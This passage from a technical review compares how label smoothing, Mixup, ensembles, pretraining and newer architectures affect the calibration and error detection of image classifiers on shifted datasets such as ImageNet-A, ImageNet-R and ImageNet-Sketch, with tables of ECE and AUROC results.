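Li, Chen and colleagues tested SURE under shift on CIFAR-10-C, not on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. SURE lowered a DenseNet's average AURC there from 30.9% to 22.9%. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes a successor, SURE+, which keeps the RegMixup loss and adds a similar one based on PixMix.

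### Soft labels and confident errors

Like Mixup, label smoothing generally improves calibration. It softens every training label by a fixed share, and Thulasidasan and colleagues got the best results with a share of 5% to 10%.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing makes confidence worse at separating errors from correct answers. They trained ImageNet classifiers that differed only in the amount of smoothing. Smoothing could raise accuracy over all images, but a user who tolerated only 1% errors among accepted answers could accept almost none of the smoothed networks' answers.

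The damage was worse under covariate shift. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch and accepted the most confident 10% of answers.

| Smoothing | Accepted photographs | Errors among them | Accepted sketches | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| 10% | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
| 20% | 6,808 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
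| 30% | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |

With 10% smoothing, the user accepts more sketches, and the share of errors among them nearly triples.

Xia and colleagues explain this through the gradient of the training loss. If $\alpha$ is the smoothed share, $K$ the number of classes and $P_{\text{error}}$ the probability that the network's answer is wrong, smoothing adds

$$\alpha\left(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

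to the gradient for the largest logit. A larger value pushes that logit down harder. With 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the extra push is 0.09 for an answer with a 10% chance of error and 0.04 for one with a 60% chance. Smoothing therefore lowers the logits of probably correct answers more than those of probable errors, which brings the two groups closer together.

Dividing each image's logits by a measure of their overall size largely repaired the confidence ranking in smoothed networks but hardly helped standard ones. Temperature scaling, by contrast, uses the same divisor for every image.

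Mixup also softens labels, but Xia and colleagues didn't test it, and their derivation doesn't directly cover it. In Mixup, the second class in the label is present in the picture, so the network can learn when to be uncertain. Still, in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) include Mixup among the popular calibration methods that often make errors no easier to find, or make them harder to find. They explain that such methods often match average confidence to accuracy by making right answers underconfident. This is a reason to doubt that Mixup's good calibration on ImageNet-R before temperature scaling would help a user reject errors there.

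### Detecting images from unknown classes

Out-of-distribution detection also uses AUROC, but to compare images from known classes with images from unknown ones, whether or not the model classifies the known ones correctly. Pinto and colleagues trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested whether their uncertainty was higher on images from three other datasets. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
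|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.61 | 96.00 | 86.44 |
| Mixup | 83.17 | 87.53 | 84.02 |
| RegMixup | 89.63 | 96.72 | 90.19 |
| SNGP | 90.61 | 95.25 | 90.01 |
| AugMix | 89.78 | 91.30 | 88.99 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 91.25 | 97.53 | 89.52 |

Mixup did worse than the standard network in 11 of 12 comparisons, which included networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tests with ResNet-50s. RegMixup did better than the standard network in all 12. AugMix had by far the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10-C, but it was nearly five points worse than the standard network at recognising SVHN's house numbers as unfamiliar.

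These scores do not always come from confidence. Pinto and colleagues chose the uncertainty measure that suited each method best, so Mixup's poor results are unlikely to come from an unsuitable measure. They used entropy for Mixup and, for most of the other methods, a measure based on the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards.

Pinto and colleagues note that their result contradicts Thulasidasan and colleagues, who had suggested that Mixup also gives reliable uncertainty on images from unknown classes. They attribute Mixup's failure to high entropy on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. The two papers may disagree partly because they use different criteria. Suppose Mixup lowers average confidence from 0.95 to 0.75 on familiar images and from 0.80 to 0.70 on unfamiliar ones. The network is then less overconfident about unknown classes, but the gap that a detector relies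 on has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.05. For detection, the results of Pinto and colleagues are more direct evidence, and they are consistent across datasets and architectures.

On ImageNet-O, all the methods tested are close to chance. RegMixup scores 57.05%, AugMix 56.91%, the standard network 55.97%, Mixup 55.54% and the ensemble 53.29%. Hendrycks and colleagues built this set from pictures of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, keeping only those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the 1,000, so the low scores partly reflect the selection. This filtering may also explain why the ensemble comes last here but first on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, just as filtering may explain the ensemble's low accuracy on ImageNet-A.

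## Surveys of many trained models, including pretrained ones

Most experiments on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R compare methods on the same network, usually a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Surveys instead compare many trained networks to find which features are associated with good calibration. In the broadest recent survey of natural shifts, pretraining on a large image collection improved calibration with every calibration method tested. On ImageNet-A, however, some pretrained networks are underconfident, whereas a ResNet-50 is overconfident, and temperature scaling makes the calibration of these pretrained networks worse.

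### 420 models on eight natural shifts

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks. None of the tasks uses ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R, but one, DomainNet, resembles ImageNet-R. Its classifiers train on photographs and are tested on clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches of the same 345 classes. The other tasks include wildlife photographs from new places, mammograms from new scanners and tissue slides with different stains.

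Some of the networks started from random weights, and others from a foundation model such as CLIP or DINOv2 (a large network pretrained on a broad image collection). The fine-tuned foundation models had lower calibration error on ordinary and shifted images with every calibration method tested. A vision transformer that started from DINOv2's weights was also better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so size doesn't explain the advantage.

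The survey also compared training losses. Without later correction, the best was a combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over several classes. This combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and it halved ECE on two sets of everyday photographs compared with ordinary training. After temperature scaling or a similar correction, no loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy. Mixup also lost most of its advantage on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R after correction. Label smoothing can also make errors harder to find, which ECE doesn't measure.

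For single networks, the most effective correction under shift used images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one texture photograph for every ten held-out images, gave each texture a label with equal probability for every class, and then fitted the temperature as usual. For an image with logits 4, 2 and 1, going from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ raises the loss by 0.29 if the first class is correct, but lowers it by 0.54 if the label is uniform. The textures therefore raise the fitted temperature.

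This simple change worked at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for covariate shift, even on medical images that look nothing like textures. But a temperature high enough for shifted images can be too high for ordinary ones, and five of the eight tasks showed a trade-off in calibration between the two.

### Scaling ensemble members before averaging

Roschewitz and colleagues built each ensemble from three trained networks, drawn at random from a pool that contained several architectures. Unlike a standard deep ensemble, these ensembles could therefore mix architectures. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single networks, with or without temperature scaling. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models had the best calibration overall.

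Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave lower calibration error on shifted images, while scaling the averaged predictions generally gave lower calibration error on ordinary ones. This is probably because averaging calibrated networks makes the ensemble underconfident, which hurts calibration on ordinary images but offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift causes. Rahaman and Thiery's advice to average first and scale afterwards is therefore best for images like those used to fit the temperature.

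The texture photographs often made ensembles' calibration worse on both shifted and ordinary images. A likely reason is that averaging had already lowered confidence enough.

These results favour ensembles more than the ResNet-50 results on ImageNet-R do. In those results, a temperature-scaled ensemble had almost the same calibration error as a temperature-scaled standard network. Pinto and colleagues scaled that ensemble after averaging, and its members all had the same architecture. Nobody has tested whether scaling before averaging or mixing architectures would help on ImageNet-R.

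### Architecture and size in 180 ImageNet models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, an older survey from Google, covers 180 models from 16 families and includes both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, scored over 200 classes. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, were the best calibrated for their accuracy. If no other model beat a given model on both accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet, the same was generally true on the shifted sets.

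Within most model families in the Google survey, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but usually better calibrated under shift, especially after temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration tended to get worse with size in networks trained from scratch. The Google survey's larger models had mostly been pretrained on much more data, which may explain the difference.

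The survey compared versions of BiT, a family of large ResNets, to isolate the effect of pretraining data. The smaller of the two networks below had almost the same ECE on ordinary ImageNet whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. The table gives ECE in per cent after temperature scaling.

| Network | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images | 300 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
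| BiT-R50x1 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 1.85 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 2.72 | 3.11 | 2.36 |

More data raised accuracy. Changing a BiT model's size or training data did not make it as well calibrated as a vision transformer of equal accuracy, so the survey suggests that architecture is a major cause of the difference.

On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, more accurate models also had lower calibration error. On ImageNet-A, however, low accuracy directly raises ECE, and the filter disadvantages BiT models because they are ResNets. ImageNet-R has no such filter, so the similar ranking there is better evidence that architecture matters.

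The survey also warns that comparisons between well-calibrated models depend on the number of bins. With few images in a bin, accuracy differs from confidence by chance, and ECE counts this difference as an error. The survey uses 100 bins of equal size, so each bin contains only 75 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 images. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidence $p$ on every image and $n$ images per bin, the expected ECE is approximately

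$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 bins, this gives 4.6% at $p = 0.5$ but 2.8% at $p = 0.9$, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated although neither has any calibration error. With 15 bins, the value at $p = 0.5$ drops to 1.8%. In the BiT family, changing the number of bins could reverse the relation between accuracy and ECE on ordinary images. The problem hardly affects a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, because its confidence is far above its accuracy in nearly every bin.

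Accuracy usually matters more than calibration when a user who can reject doubtful answers is choosing between models. The survey compared two BiT models, one with 8 points lower error and the other with 0.9 points lower ECE. The more accurate model had the lower total cost when the user rejected at most 70% of answers.

### Newer networks that are too cautious

The Google survey predates several widely used networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three of them (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin). All three newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% versus 3.8%). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for ViT.

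On ImageNet-V2, a mild shift, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. If the newer networks stayed underconfident in every bin and the older ones overconfident, the shift moved both groups toward overconfidence by similar amounts, and the newer networks improved only because they started out underconfident.

The newer networks' advantage on ImageNet-A seems to go beyond this. The older networks became severely overconfident on it, whereas ECE stayed about the same for the newer ones and fell slightly for ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt was still underconfident on ImageNet-A, so its confidence must have dropped almost as much as its accuracy. None of the ResNet-50s in the comparisons of uncertainty methods show this pattern.

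Temperature scaling tuned on ordinary images made ConvNeXt and EVA worse calibrated on ImageNet-A, although it helped ResNet-50 and ViT. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1, which can raise confidence much more on difficult images than on easy ones. If a network with 200 classes spreads the probability outside its top class evenly over the other 199, a temperature of 0.8 raises a confidence of 0.90 to 0.98, but a confidence of 0.50 to 0.79. A temperature that adds 8 points on easy images can therefore add 29 on hard ones, enough to turn underconfidence into a larger overconfidence.

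Hekler and colleagues found the same problem on corrupted images, where temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity level 4 and by 3.4 points at level 5. So although a temperature-scaled ResNet-50 is a strong baseline on ImageNet-A, not every temperature-scaled network is. After scaling, the newer networks still had lower ECE than the older ones.

Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation as possible reasons the newer networks are underconfident, but they do not establish the cause. The study does not separately test the effects of mixup and label smoothing, which would produce this kind of underconfidence.

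Overconfidence matters less for the leading pretrained models, which classify more than 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. A model with 92.6% accuracy that is overconfident in every bin can have an ECE of at most 7.4%, because its average confidence cannot exceed 100%.

Researchers have also started to measure the calibration of adapted versions of CLIP on both sets. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a new calibration method for prompt tuning, which adapts such a model by learning extra inputs instead of changing its weights. It reports a consistent advantage on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and two other shifted sets. In the Google survey, CLIP without adaptation was well calibrated for its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. SimCLR, which learns from images without labels, was worse calibrated than supervised ResNets of the same accuracy.

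### What each part of Plex contributes

Plex tests whether uncertainty methods still help after large-scale pretraining. Tran and colleagues built an image version that combines BatchEnsemble with an output layer that models label noise, and a text version that has a Gaussian-process output layer instead. They also tried the Gaussian-process layer separately on images.

They used this layer without spectral normalisation, arguing that a pretrained network's features already reflect meaningful differences between inputs. This is consistent with the later ResNet-50 experiments, where spectral normalisation added little.

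Tran and colleagues report ECE averaged over six sets, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The image version of Plex lowered this average by about 3% (probably percentage points) compared with the same pretrained transformer without Plex's additions. The average doesn't show how much ECE changed on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. Two of the six sets are ordinary test images relabeled by several people, so their images have not shifted.

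The study reports accuracy, NLL and the Brier score separately for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. All three improved with larger networks. Pretraining on JFT, Google's private collection of web images, worked better than pretraining on ImageNet-21k. A large transformer with BatchEnsemble also did better than one without it. Because NLL and the Brier score depend on accuracy, these results do not show how much BatchEnsemble improved calibration.

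The Gaussian-process layer improved the average ranking over 139 measures for image tasks, but did not help detect scene photographs that fall outside ImageNet's classes. The AUROC was 82.8% without the layer, 82.4% with it added during fine-tuning, and 82.7% with the label-noise layer.

Tran and colleagues also tested full ensembles of four transformers. They combined their uncertainty measures into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

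| Networks | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|
| One transformer | 92.71 |
| Four fine-tuned copies of one pretrained transformer | 92.83 |
| Four separately pretrained transformers | 93.44 |

Most of the benefit of ensembling required pretraining each member separately. Copies that start from the same pretrained weights probably remain too similar to make different predictions often. A good ensemble therefore takes far more computation than one made of ResNet-50s, because every member needs its own pretraining run. A single transformer of the next larger size, which takes about as much computation as four smaller ones, also tended to do better overall than an ensemble of four.

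However, better pretraining does not guarantee better calibration. A network's loss on held-out pretraining images predicted its results on most of the tasks, but not its calibration error or its AUROC for finding errors.

### Uncertainty about unfamiliar classes

Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) report in *URL* that Galil and colleagues (2023) compared more than 500 ImageNet classifiers and found that vision transformers gave the best uncertainty estimates. That comparison used ordinary images. Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether such estimates remain useful on new kinds of birds, cars and products, which is a harder problem than covariate shift because these classes are not in ImageNet.

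One study trained ResNet-50s and vision transformers on ImageNet with eleven methods, including SNGP and a type of ensemble. For each new image, it found the image with the most similar features and counted the pair as correct if both belonged to the same class. It computed the AUROC, which here is the chance that an incorrect match has higher uncertainty than a correct one.

The best methods reached an average of 0.569, where 0.5 is chance. A ResNet-50 trained directly on the new classes reached 0.68. SNGP did comparatively well with transformers, but ensembles did not give useful estimates. To save computation, the ensemble members shared everything except their output layers, so the result is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks. Methods that estimated uncertainty well on ImageNet did not necessarily do so on the new images.

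### Expectation Consistency Loss

Pretraining improves calibration without using any images from the shifted set. If such images are available without labels, a network can also train on them directly. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, start by proving when calibration survives covariate shift. For the top label, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[P(\hat y = y \mid x) \mid \hat p = p\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\bigl[P(\hat y = y \mid x) \mid \hat p = p\bigr] \quad \text{for every } p.$$

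For a network to stay calibrated after a shift, its accuracy among images with the same confidence must stay the same, even if the images look completely different. For example, a network that is right on 80% of the photographs to which it gives confidence 0.8 stays calibrated at that level if it is also right on 80% of the paintings to which it gives confidence 0.8.

The training method tries to enforce this condition. A second output layer estimates the probability that each answer is right, using what it has learned from labelled images. The loss sorts images into bins by confidence and compares the average estimates:

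$$L = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m^{\text{test}}|}{n_{\text{test}}}\,\bigl|\bar q_m^{\text{train}} - \bar q_m^{\text{test}}\bigr|$$

Here $\bar q_m$ is the average estimate in bin $m$. If the photographs in a bin average 0.8 and the paintings 0.6, the bin has a penalty of 0.2 times its share of the paintings. The network can reduce the penalty by giving the two groups different confidences. Training minimises this loss together with ordinary cross-entropy.

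Dong and colleagues tested the method on digits, drawings and paintings, including ImageNet-Sketch, but not on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. In the hardest digit test, networks trained on two sets of handwritten digits classified photographs of house numbers. The table gives ECE in per cent.

| Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Expectation Consistency Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 21.5 |
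| ResNet-20 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 36.8 |
| DenseNet-40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 38.4 |

Accuracy changed by no more than about two points, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. The remaining errors are large, and the method had an advantage over temperature scaling because it had access to the unlabelled house numbers during training.

The method depends on the second output layer's estimates. On ImageNet-A, it would probably share SNGP's weakness with images whose features resemble those of the wrong class, because the second layer would also rate the wrong answers as likely to be right. It is more likely to work on ImageNet-R, where images look different from photographs and many answers are still correct.

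### Networks that differ in several ways

A survey of trained networks can show that a feature correlates with good calibration, but seldom that it is the cause. The networks that Hekler and colleagues compared differ in architecture, pretraining data and training procedure at the same time. ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection similar to the one used for the newer networks, yet it became overconfident under shift like the other older networks. The amount of pretraining data therefore cannot fully explain the differences in calibration.

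The experiments that isolate pretraining also gave different results. Pretraining on more data hardly changed BiT's calibration on ordinary ImageNet, while Roschewitz and colleagues found that starting from DINOv2 clearly improved a vision transformer's calibration under shift. These findings are compatible, because every BiT model learned from at least 1.3 million labelled images, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with no pretraining, mostly on much smaller datasets. DINOv2 also learns without labels, so its benefit may come from its training method as well as the amount of data.

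Pretraining collections may also contain pictures like those in the test set, in which case good calibration on that set would not show how a network handles a real shift. Hekler and colleagues found some support for this explanation by fine-tuning networks on medical images. On altered photographs of skin lesions, the newer networks' calibration error again rose with their classification error. The researchers conclude that the unusual robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar data.

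Tran and colleagues' results on retinal photographs suggest that exposure to similar images is not the only reason pretraining helps. Their networks learned to detect an eye disease in photographs from the United States and then classified photographs taken in India with different equipment. The table compares the best earlier ensemble of ResNet-50s, which had no pretraining, with a single transformer pretrained on JFT but without Plex's additions.

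| Network | Accuracy, United States (%) | NLL, United States | Accuracy, India (%) | NLL, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 ensemble | 91.6 | 0.25 | 87.6 | 0.92 |
| Pretrained transformer | 88.7 | 0.30 | 85.5 | 0.49 |

The transformer was less accurate in both countries, but its NLL on the Indian photographs was almost half that of the ensemble. It must have assigned less confidence to wrong answers or spread its probabilities better. Web collections probably contain few retinal photographs, so similar pretraining images are unlikely to explain the result. The transformer and the ensemble differ in both architecture and pretraining, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.
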